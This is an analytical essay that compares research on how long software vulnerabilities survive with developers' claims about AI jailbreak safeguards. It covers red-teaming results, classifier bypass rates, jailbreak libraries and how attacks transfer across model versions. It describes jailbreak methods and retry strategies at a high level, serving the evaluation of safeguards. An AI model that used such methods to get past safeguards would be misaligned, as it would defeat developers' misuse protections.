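# What research on the lifetime of software vulnerabilities implies for claims about AI model safeguards

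## Software flaws, model safeguards and the claims made for them

Companies that build large AI models test them for misuse before release. They pay or invite people to attack the new model, a practice known as red-teaming, and record whether the attackers can get help that the model should withhold, such as working code for a cyberattack. The results usually appear in a system card, a long public document on the model's abilities, risks and tests. Often, skilled attackers have tried for many hours and found no serious way past the safeguards. After release, some users will continue to attack the model for as long as the company offers it. How well do the test results predict whether the safeguards will hold during that time?

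People in software security have faced a version of this question for much longer, and researchers have measured how long flaws survive, how often a second person finds the same flaw, whether fixing flaws leaves fewer to find, and what buyers pay for a working attack. Whether any of this helps with AI models depends on how similar software flaws are to flaws in model safeguards, and on exactly what AI developers claim.

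### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, and disclosure means telling the maker, or later the public. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found a batch of crashes in version 147 of the Firefox web browser, and some of them came from vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then repaired the code, and the repair (the patch) reached users in Firefox 148. A vulnerability's lifetime is the time between two such events, for example from private discovery to public disclosure.

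An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability, and writing one can be hard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports an experiment with those same Firefox crashes. Each model was given a test copy of the browser's JavaScript engine, without some of the usual defences, and had to write an exploit that read a secret and copied it to another directory. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%, a difference due to the attacker's skill, since both worked with the same flaws.

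### What stands between a user and a harmful answer

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples until it refuses requests that company policy forbids. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful, even when the model itself does not refuse.

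The classifiers in Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, work in two stages. A small classifier, called a probe, screens all traffic using the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Anything suspicious goes to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, blocked requests then go to the less capable Opus 4.8. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with these blocks lifted.

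OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower "safety reasoner" assigns the response to a threat category and blocks high-risk responses. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, activation classifiers also run while the model is writing and can pause the answer for a further check. Both companies also search past conversations for misuse, which can catch patterns that no single message reveals, but only after the model has answered.

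OpenAI trains refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two layers do not share the same weaknesses. An attacker who talks the model out of refusing must still get past the classifiers. An Anthropic spokesperson made this point to SecurityWeek in June 2026, when a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5.

Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and the developer chooses which mistake is more common. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the threshold low enough to block many requests it knew were probably benign. A bypass that gets only slightly past this "safety margin" reaches material of little use to an attacker. The margin also causes needless refusals for ordinary users.

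A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one task or a few, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests without being redesigned for each. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's reason is that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and the attacker's effort rises exponentially if every exchange needs its own jailbreak.

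That argument holds only if one block ruins the whole attempt. Suppose each step gets past the safeguards with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. If any block forces the attacker to start over, a chain of 50 steps succeeds with probability 0.9^50, about 0.005, or once in 200 attempts. An attacker who can retry just the blocked step needs about 56 tries in total (50/0.9), and that number grows only in proportion to the length of the chain. So it matters a good deal whether a blocked attacker loses one message, the session or the account.

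### Four forms of robustness claim

A robustness claim is a statement by a developer or evaluator about how well safeguards resist attack. The 2026 system cards and launch posts contain four kinds, which differ in how much a reader can infer from them.

**No universal jailbreak found in N hours.** Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic ran a public bounty that drew about 100,000 attempts, which it estimated at about 1,000 hours of effort. Anthropic wrote that the process "has not resulted in a single universal jailbreak". It disclosed that participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's, and that they could not automate attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. Paying Fable 5 customers with API access face none of these limits.

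Later versions of the claim tend to omit its conditions. Three days after launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reported thousands of hours of testing across all testers, again with no universal jailbreak, but did not mention those conditions. It did concede that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Testing hours are also not a standard unit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Claude Fable 5.1, reports that one specialist firm found no universal jailbreak in roughly 74 hours, and nobody has published a way to convert between those hours and the bounty's.

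Developers also define "universal" differently. Anthropic uses it for a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. OpenAI's outside testers used a looser first-pass rule, which required harmful output on multiple examples, before the company tried an attack on longer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 in only a few hours. The jailbreak drew answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but could not yet reliably complete long tasks. Anthropic did not count this jailbreak as universal, though it might well have qualified under OpenAI's first-pass rule.

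**A block rate on a test set.** In a post on its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that "Astra refuses 91.5% of requests" in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. For the GPT-5.6 monitoring system, OpenAI reported recall, the share of harmful examples that the system flags, of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity figure does not mean that an attacker has a one-in-five chance of evading the system. OpenAI filled the test set with deliberately hard cases, so ordinary misuse may get through less often. A determined attacker may get through much more often, because attackers can adapt to what gets blocked, unlike a fixed list of examples.

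One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the model complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests. UK AISI instead invented an attack specifically for that version and had a working single-turn jailbreak within hours.

Safety results also depend on the model's configuration. On one set of harmful prompts, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the programming interface alone and 99.53% of the time on the company's consumer site, which adds standing instructions to every conversation. Neither figure includes the effect of the production classifiers.

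A **time to break** is the working time a given attacker needs to find a jailbreak of a stated standard. It comes closest to what security researchers measure in software. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The claim includes a class of attacker and a rough duration, which is more than most claims include. It is still a forecast, and Anthropic did not specify the team's size, its level of access or what would count as a break.

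It is also unclear when to start measuring the time an attack takes. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming firm, had already developed an approach against an earlier version, then spent five days adapting it to Fable 5's launch safeguards. The five days exclude that earlier work, so the figure is too low for a team starting without it. Comparisons by a single tester are more reliable. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. But UK AISI warned against using its time on Fable 5 for such a comparison, because it had to rework its methods for long tasks during a short testing window.

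After outside researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and announced that the technique was now "blocked in over 99% of cases". If exactly 1% of attempts still succeeded, each independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail to help an attacker, so their quality matters as much as their number.

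OpenAI made a similar claim for GPT-5.6. Its best automatically discovered universal jailbreak solved 10.0% of the tasks in a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, and 0% after further work on the safeguards. Such figures show that a repair works against the attack that prompted it, but they show little about similar attacks. Before launch, OpenAI also worked to fix jailbreaks reported by UK AISI, which expected more red-teaming to find similar ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added regression testing, a software practice that guards against the return of old flaws by running past failures against each new version.

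### Why compare jailbreaks with software flaws

Software vendors and AI companies both ship products with an unknown number of flaws, and outsiders search for them. A failed search is ambiguous, because there may be little to find or the searchers may have been too few or too hurried. AI companies have already adopted much of the software industry's system for finding and reporting flaws. Anthropic, for example, pays bounties and takes jailbreak reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws. But AI companies lack the software industry's long record. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that disclosure practices in software have evolved over 40 years and have in many cases shortened the time from discovery to repair.

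CSET also listed ways in which flaws in machine-learning systems differ from ordinary software flaws, and some of these hold up better than others. It expected patches to be partial and to have drawbacks, which fits the Fable 5 repair, since the new classifier left part of the problem unfixed and flagged more innocent coding requests. It also expected attacks to be brittle and to fail often. That expectation looks weaker now that UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every round of its cyber testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours and with the model's abilities apparently intact, although its testers had more access than a real attacker would. CSET also thought a flaw might be specific to one user's version of a system, but that applies poorly to a chatbot that one company serves to everybody.

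Three differences affect whether the security measures can transfer. The first is that a language model's answers vary between runs, so the same prompt may fail now and work a minute later. Some software exploits are unreliable too, but removing the faulty code stops them altogether. A jailbreak has a success rate, and somebody has to decide how high that rate must be for the jailbreak to count as found and how low for it to count as fixed.

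Flaws in a model are also hard to pin down because, as CSET points out, training data shapes the model's behaviour. Two people who report the same faulty line of code in Firefox have plainly found one flaw, but two people with differently worded jailbreaks may have found one weakness or two, and there is no line of code to check. This uncertainty affects any count of how many flaws remain or how often people find the same one.

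Finally, the developer's policy defines which requests count as harmful, and the developer can change it. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and warns that its classifiers may change over time. Fable 5's classifiers often blocked searches of source code for vulnerabilities, but Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, allows them for any user. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of the new model. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy permitted the requests in all 11, although four of the sessions had contributed to a working exploit.

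## How long software vulnerabilities survive

A programmer writes a flaw into a program. Somebody later discovers it, an attacker may use it, the maker learns of it and releases a patch, the public reads about it, and users install the patch. Security researchers have called several different stretches of this history the flaw's "lifetime", and their figures run from weeks to most of a decade. Four stretches matter here:

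- introduction to fix: the time the flaw sits in the code, whether or not anybody knows of it;
- private discovery to public disclosure: the time a finder can keep it secret;
- first attack to disclosure: the time attackers use it before defenders hear of it;
- disclosure to installed patch: the time a user stays exposed to a flaw that anybody can read about.

Suppose a flaw enters the code in 2010, a private team finds it in 2014, attacks begin in 2016, the software maker announces and fixes it in 2017, and a slow customer installs the patch in 2019. The flaw's lifetime is seven years if measured from its introduction to the fix, three years from private discovery to disclosure, one year from the first attacks to disclosure, or two years from the fix to the customer's installation of the patch. The time from private discovery to disclosure is most relevant to model safeguards, because it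 measures how long somebody can hold a working attack without the developer knowing. It is also the hardest to measure, since people who hold secret flaws rarely publish their records.

### The RAND stockpile

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) is a study published by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. It uses data on 207 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, that RAND obtained from a private research group. The study calls the group BUSBY to protect its anonymity. Some BUSBY researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The data exclude another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive. These were mostly recent and presumably still secret, so excluding them probably makes lifetimes look a little shorter than they were.

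Three analysts spent a week going through BUSBY's code and notes. They measured a flaw's lifetime from the day BUSBY had found it and judged it worth an exploit to the day an outsider made it public. To check whether a flaw had become public, they spent 30 to 45 minutes searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the web for details specific to it. They counted a flaw as public even if somebody had posted it as an ordinary bug without noticing that it mattered for security. Running the old exploit against the newest version of the product would have been a better test, but they had permission to do that in only a few cases.

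By these rules 79 of the 207 were alive and 83 dead, including eight that BUSBY itself had disclosed. The other 45 fitted neither group. In 21 cases the maker had rewritten the code and removed the flaw without knowing it was there, and in 24 the analysts could not tell. (The study's summary describes over half of the flaws as publicly unknown, which is true only if one counts both of these groups as unknown.)

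Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because the software's maker changes the code, and fewer because someone else finds the flaw. Ablon and Bogart left the cases where the code changed out of their lifetime estimates, so the estimates describe how long a flaw stays secret. An exploit will often stop working on the current version sooner than that.

### Estimating a lifetime when half the flaws are still alive

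The lifetime analysis used 127 flaws with usable dates, of which 64 were still secret when the study ended. Averaging the lifetimes of only the other 63, and assuming each ended in the middle of its final year, gives about 2.3 years. That is far too low, because it leaves out the flaws that were still secret, which are likely to include the longest-lasting ones. Counting those 64 as if their lifetimes had all ended on the study's last day gives 3.4 years, which is also too low.

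Statisticians call the 64 survivors censored because we know only a minimum lifetime for each. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are alive at the end of a trial, and they developed survival analysis to deal with it. Its basic tool is the survival curve, S(t), which gives the share of flaws still alive t years after birth.

RAND's yearly figures show how to calculate a survival curve. Of the 127 flaws that entered their first year, 26 died and 5 left the count because the study ended before they were a year old. If each of those 5 counts for half a year, the number at risk was 124.5, so 20.9% died and 79.1% survived. Of the 96 flaws that entered their second year, 10 died and 7 left the count, so 89.2% survived by the same calculation. The share that survives at least two years is therefore 0.791 × 0.892, or about 0.71. The flaws that left the count are called censored,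 and each contributes only for the time it was observed. Ablon and Bogart used the Kaplan-Meier method, which applies the same calculation at the exact time of each death instead of once a year.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a flaw still alive will die. If it is constant at h, the curve and the mean lifetime are

S(t) = e^(−ht), mean = 1/h.

Dividing the number of deaths by the total time under observation gives an estimate of h. The flaws in BUSBY were observed for about 435 years in total, so h is 63/435, or 0.145 a year, and the mean lifetime is 1/h, or 6.9 years. If the hazard is constant, a flaw that has already stayed secret for five years will stay secret for another 6.9 on average, just like a new one.

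The formula also predicts that a quarter of the flaws will have died by 2.0 years and three quarters by 9.6 years. The first figure comes from setting e^(−t/6.9) equal to 0.75, which gives t = 6.9 × ln(4/3), and the second from setting it to 0.25, which gives t = 6.9 × ln 4.

| Share of flaws dead | Constant hazard, mean 6.9 years | RAND's survival curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 years | 1.51 years |
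| 50% | 4.8 years | 5.07 years |
| 75% | 9.6 years | 9.53 years |

The formula fits well except in the first year, when 26 flaws died against a prediction of about 17. The uncertainty is wide enough that Ablon and Bogart treated the hazard as roughly constant, which is defensible with so few deaths. But the early excess may be real, and a mix of easy and hard-to-find flaws would produce one. If half the flaws have a hazard of 0.5 a year and half have a hazard of 0.05, the average hazard starts at 0.275. After five years, 92% of the easy flaws are gone and the average among the survivors has fallen to about 0.09, although no single flaw has become harder to find.

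The late end of the curve is based on very few flaws, with only seven still under observation at eight years and three at nine. The observed curve never reaches zero, so the 6.9-year mean depends on a formula that extends it. About 1.6 of those years come from beyond the tenth year, where the data included only one flaw. Two other standard formulas also fitted reasonably well, but the choice of formula affects the median of about five years much less than the mean.

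The study's confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years describes uncertainty about the mean lifetime. People also misread this interval, and the study's own summary wrongly describes it as the range in which any given exploit is likely to die. With a constant hazard, only about 18% of flaws would die between those two ages. Individual lifetimes range from months to more than a decade.

### Traits, preparation time and a single supplier

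Ablon and Bogart tested whether some kinds of flaw survive longer than others, which would help a maker decide where to concentrate its search. They compared flaws by the type of programming mistake, the platform, whether the source code was open, and the class of exploit (for example, whether it works remotely), and found no statistically significant difference. Flaws in open-source code had an estimated mean lifetime of 6.5 years, and flaws in closed code 6.9. But with only 63 deaths spread across so many categories, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The estimates were 8.6 years for Linux flaws (confidence interval 5.3 to 14.1) and 6.4 years for Windows flaws (4.3 to 9.4), but these intervals are wide and overlap.

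Once BUSBY had found a flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, with a range from 1 day to 955. These are calendar days, so they may include months when a developer had put a difficult project aside. Several exploit developers said that finding the flaw took roughly another two weeks to three months. Neither figure includes failed searches. The time BUSBY spent on an exploit was unrelated to how long the exploit lasted. An attack that takes weeks to prepare may therefore keep working for years, and a robustness claim stated as a time to break covers only the preparation.

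Ablon, in conference slides also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, cautioned that these results generalise only to similar datasets. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, called BUSBY's dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic. Outsiders cannot check it because BUSBY is anonymous. BUSBY's own purchases suggest that how long exploits last depends on who supplies them. It bought nine of its exploits from third parties. Software makers rewrote the code behind two of these, and the other seven lasted an average of 521 days.

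Clary's more serious objection is that the study counts a flaw as dead when it becomes public. A government that keeps a flaw secret wants to know when a rival finds it, and the rival will keep it secret too. Several parties may therefore know of the same flaw during a "life" of seven years. Clary also allowed that the error could go the other way, since rival agencies may search quite different software. Secret rediscovery is the greater worry for a model developer, because several people may have a jailbreak that has not become public.

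### From the faulty line to the fix

Open-source projects keep a public record of every change to their code, so outsiders can measure how long a flaw was there before it was fixed. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) does this for 11 projects written mainly in C and C++. For each flaw, the researchers started from the change that fixed it and used a standard command to find which earlier changes had last touched the lines around the repair. They took a weighted average of those changes' dates as the date the flaw was introduced.

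They checked the method on 1,171 flaws that maintainers or researchers had already traced to their origin. It overestimated lifetimes by 117 days on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 932 days. An estimate for a single flaw is therefore nearly useless, but averages over a hundred or more are fairly reliable because the errors mostly cancel.

Across 5,436 flaws, the mean lifetime was 1,501 days, a little over four years, and the median was 1,078 days. The mean was 758 days for Chromium, the code on which Google builds Chrome, 1,339 for Firefox, 1,733 for the Linux kernel, and 2,602 for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. As with BUSBY's flaws, a constant hazard fits the distribution of lifetimes well, at least up to about 5,000 days.

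These averages include only flaws that somebody found and fixed, whereas RAND could also include surviving flaws as censored observations. If RAND had counted only flaws whose lifetimes had ended, its mean would have been 2.3 years instead of 6.9. The averages here must also be too low, though nobody knows by how much. The error is probably larger for young projects, which have not existed long enough to have old flaws.

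In the larger sample, some types of flaw seemed to last longer than others when all projects were pooled, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the difference vanished when they looked at Linux, Chromium and Firefox separately. It had arisen because different projects contain different mixes of flaws. This makes it seem more likely that RAND found no trait that predicts how long a flaw lasts because none exists, and less likely that it had too little data.

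The average age of flaws when they were repaired also rose, by about 43 days per calendar year. The rise was clear in three projects, less certain in four and absent in the other four. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that developers were introducing new flaws about as fast as they removed old ones than that they were introducing fewer and working through the old ones. If developers were introducing fewer, old flaws should make up a growing share of repairs and the shape of the distribution should change. The distribution kept its shape and stretched roughly in step with the age of the code.

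### Flaws already in use

A secret flaw does no harm until someone exploits it. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured how long attackers exploit a flaw before it becomes public. Working at the antivirus company Symantec, they listed malicious files known to exploit flaws that were already public. They then searched a log of programs downloaded on 11 million real computers to find when each file first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw's disclosure date, attackers had been using a zero-day.

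They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. The attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a mean of 312 days. Fifteen of the 18 flaws turned up on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines, which may help explain why they escaped notice.

The log starts in February 2008, and the earliest sightings of two of the flaws fall in that month, so those attacks may well have begun earlier. One of the two was a Windows flaw also used by the Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Bilge and Dumitras therefore described the durations they measured as lower bounds. Their method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had already reported, many because the malicious file changed form from one victim to the next.

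The difference between 312 days and RAND's 6.9 years does not show that using a flaw exposes it, because the 312-day count starts later in a flaw's history and the two samples have little in common. The exploit developers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart did not believe that use by customers had exposed any of their flaws, although customers do not tell them when or how they use an exploit.

The number of attacks rose after disclosure by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, as other criminals began exploiting flaws that many users had yet to patch. Bilge and Dumitras could not determine how quickly the attacks declined, because 58% of the antivirus signatures linked to these flaws were still producing detections when they wrote. Users understandably put off patching, since by one estimate a typical Windows user had 14 separate update mechanisms to manage. A company that runs its own model has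 an advantage here because it can change a classifier for every user at once.

### Fixed but not announced

Disclosure is also harder to date than these studies might suggest. For *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026), Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues examined 20,951 flaws that had left dated traces on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They measured the time between each flaw's first trace and its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The median gap was 35 days, but for 3,228 flaws (15.4%), which they call protracted, it was a year or more.

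The team then read the histories of 94 protracted cases. The median time to a patch was only 9 days, but the median time to disclosure was 619 days. In 65 of the cases, the developers fixed the flaw long before the database entry appeared, usually with no recorded explanation for the delay. Using the public announcement to date the end of these flaws would put it well over a year too late. The delay also puts users at risk, because an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix in the public code before users know they need the update.

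Other delays came before the repair. In 27 cases maintainers thought the problem was minor, put other work first or doubted that it was a vulnerability, and in 16 the project had become inactive. The maintainers of the Glances project acknowledged a report in February 2017, repeatedly postponed the work from one release to the next, and patched the flaw in July 2021. In another project the first patch arrived two days after the report but did not work, and the next attempt came about 17 months later. A flaw can therefore remain unfixed for years after it is found, even when the finder reports it to the right people.

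### How much a quiet year is worth

The Linux kernel suggests that vulnerabilities can survive for years even in closely examined software. From about 2016, open-source developers widely used modern fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for failures. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected a burst of discoveries of old flaws, then a fall in lifetimes as the tools began to catch new flaws early. They saw no such fall for memory errors, the type that fuzzers are best at finding. Two of the oldest flaws in the data they traced by hand, each about 13 years old, were in the kernel's USB code. One researcher reported a batch of USB flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different team with a new tool later found more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively.

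A former manager of exploit developers gave Ablon and Bogart a similar view from the attacker's side. The manager thought the best sign that a flaw will last is that it belongs to a class other researchers have already examined thoroughly, such as bugs in font handling. Other researchers they interviewed agreed. RAND's data could not test this opinion, but it fits the earlier example of a mixed stock. A thorough search removes the flaws that kind of search can find, so those that remain are hard to find by the same means.

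RAND's hazard rate can be used to estimate roughly how much a lack of reports lowers the probability that a flaw exists. A tester might start out thinking that a product is equally likely to contain one flaw like those in BUSBY or none. At RAND's rate, such a flaw stays out of public view for a year with probability e^(−0.145), or 0.865. After a year without any report, the probability that the flaw exists has fallen from 50% to 46%, and after five years without one it is still 33%. The rate reflects the efforts of whoever was searching between 2002 and 2016, so a well-paid team that concentrates on one product should find flaws faster, and the AI-driven searches of recent years may too.

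The result changes if the tester is deciding between ten such flaws and none. If each flaw is discovered independently, the probability that all ten stay hidden for a year is 0.23, so a year without a discovery lowers the tester's probability that the flaws exist from 50% to 19%. A year without a discovery is therefore fair evidence against a large number of flaws but hardly any evidence against a single one.

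## How long jailbreaks survive

RAND measured how long a flaw lasted from the day BUSBY found it to the day it became public. A jailbreak's lifetime can start on the day a finder first gets the attack to meet a stated standard on a particular model, such as detailed answers to most of a list of harmful requests. The end date is harder to define because jailbreaks stop working for several reasons. The developer may learn of the attack and train a classifier against it. The developer may also stop it by accident, by releasing a new model or adjusting safeguards without having seen the attack. Or the developer may retire the model, which ends every jailbreak that worked only on that model.

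When a model is retired before a jailbreak is fixed, nobody will learn when the fix would have come. Studies of how long jailbreaks go unfixed should therefore treat retirement as censoring, like the end of RAND's study. For an attacker, retirement matters only if the jailbreak fails on the replacement model.

A jailbreak can also partly stop working. If its success rate falls from 90% to 10%, an attacker who usually needed one try now needs ten on average. Its measured lifetime therefore depends on the success rate below which it counts as no longer working.

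Whether a jailbreak appears to still work depends partly on how researchers grade the answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three models. One type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when they searched the answers for keywords, but 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the content. The number of tries matters too. When they sent each request 100 times unchanged, the success rate was 100% by keywords and 50% by the stricter grader, so a jailbreak that fails a single test may still work.

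### 0DIN's library of known jailbreaks

Mozilla founded 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, in 2024. 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and keeps a library of them to run against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. Hall called 11 a minimum because the testing was cut short when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 under a government order.

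These counts give survival rates of 70% (91/130) from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and 12% (11/91) from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 only if 0DIN ran the same library each time. Hall wrote that 0DIN runs its "entire catalog" on every new model, but the catalogue can grow between runs because a worldwide network of researchers keeps submitting new attacks. 0DIN's public scorecards for Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 suggest that it did grow.

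| Model | Test reports | Average attempts per report | 0DIN's attack success score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (retired) | 11 | 1,232 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 1,382 | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44 | 1,382 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 1,384 | 7.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 1,683 | 0.7% |

The three reports on Fable 5 contain 33 successes, or 11 each, which matches Hall's number. Each report covers 1,683 attempts, about a fifth more than the average report on Opus 4.7. But 130 is also 7.7% of 1,683, the same percentage as the score on Opus 4.7's card, so 0DIN may have rerun the larger set on the older model before it published the comparison, though Hall does not say whether it did. 0DIN advertises only "400+" attack probes, which suggests that many of the 1,683 attempts are variants of one another. If so, the 11 successes may come from fewer than 11 separate jailbreaks.

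The ratios are still useful as upper limits even if the library grew. The 91 successes on Opus 4.8 include every jailbreak that carried over from Opus 4.7, plus any that worked only on the newer model. So at most 70% of the 130 that worked on Opus 4.7 carried over, as long as 0DIN included all of them in the later run. By the same reasoning, at most 12% of those that worked on Opus 4.8 also worked on Fable 5, and at most 11 of the original 130 (8.5%) worked on all three models. Further testing of Fable 5 might have raised the last two limits.

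Hall also claimed that every Anthropic release stops more of the old techniques. The scorecards don't fit this claim well, since the score more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. The increase may be due to how the library is built. Researchers submit jailbreaks that work on the models available at the time, so each batch tends to work best on recent models, and a model that outsiders have not yet attacked has an advantage. Fable 5's low count is good evidence that old jailbreaks rarely worked on it, but weak evidence of how hard it was to find new ones.

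0DIN has a commercial interest in these numbers because it gains when companies worry about old jailbreaks. Hall's post advertises the scanner 0DIN sells, which is built on its library. 0DIN also sells a subscription that gives customers the full prompts and early access to new ones. Still, a fall from 130 to 11 is not the most alarming result it could have published. A bigger problem is that outsiders cannot inspect the library or see which jailbreaks survived.

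The counts also don't measure how long a jailbreak lasts on a single model. 0DIN does date its individual records. For example, it lists a jailbreak of three Claude models as disclosed on 19 August 2025 and published on 11 August 2026. If 0DIN also recorded the last day each attack worked, it could draw a survival curve like RAND's.

### Old attacks on new models

Early attempts to track jailbreaks over time relied on what people posted online. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website that listed current jailbreaks, to collect 3,900 examples from February to December 2023. It describes a pattern in which someone discovers and shares a jailbreak, and many others then adopt it. Such records show when a jailbreak was popular, but they are a poor guide to when it stopped working. The models of 2023 are also long out of date.

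In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested old attacks on current models, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful. Fixed templates, which disguise every request in the same way, succeeded only 80 times in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times in as many attempts on Fable 5 (0.04%). Attacks in which another AI model searched for a working prompt, adjusting it after each refusal, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5.

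Franco also tried a method in which the attacking model rewrites a request once, to make it more persuasive, without seeing any reply. It worked on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.42% to Fable 5 and 7.63% to the later Fable 5.1. Anyone tracking the method would have wrongly dismissed it after the Fable 5 result. Part of the later increase may be due to the newer attacking model Franco used against Fable 5.1. Either way, the method outlasted the individual prompts. A developer can shorten the average lifetime of prompts by blocking them, but attackers can still use the method to produce new ones.

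The techniques behind jailbreaks also seem to last longer than the finished prompts. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research in which one of them combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

Much of UK AISI's 40-fold difference in the time needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart may be the extra time it takes to find a new attack when no known one works. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, explained in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team broke the older model in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, while the newer one took more than seven hours. Davies also reported that one model withstood attack for about five hours on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful topics,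 so a jailbreak that no longer works on one subject may still work on another.

*JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer releases. But smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they could not follow a complicated attack well enough to give a harmful answer. An attack that fails on a weak model may therefore start to work on a more capable successor, which is a way that software flaws rarely arise.

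### Jailbreaks that end by accident

A jailbreak may fail on the next model because the developer improved the safeguards, or only because the new model is different. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, offers a way to tell these apart. Mitra used an automated search to build a collection of attacks against each of four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models (which anyone can download), then tested each collection on the other three generations. Between 12.3% and 33.7% of the attacks in a collection worked on the model they were built for, and between 1.4% and 7.9% worked on another generation.

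Of the attacks built for Gemma 3, 33.7% worked on Gemma 3 and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the attacks that succeeded on Gemma 3 (2.4/33.7) also succeeded on Gemma 4. Better safeguards cannot be the whole reason, because attacks built for later generations worked only 4.7% to 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1, the oldest. Most of the attacks seem to have depended on the peculiarities of one model.

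Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much randomness in training affects which jailbreaks work. They trained 150 small models on 25 sets of data, changing only the random elements of training within each set, and sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model 20 times. They called a prompt reliable if the model failed to refuse it at least 90% of the time. Of the reliable prompts, 75.0% stayed reliable when they repeated only the safety training with the examples in a different order, and 60.9% did when they repeated the whole training process on the same data.

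So a developer can disable some jailbreaks by training again, without knowing that they exist. But most of the prompts counted as lost in this experiment seem to have become less reliable rather than stopped working. Chang and colleagues also found that the tenth of prompts that worked best on each model worked 99.4% as often after new safety training, and 93.1% as often after a complete rerun. Measurement noise accounts for some of the other losses, since a prompt that truly works 90% of the time will reach 18 successes out of 20 in only about 68% of tests.

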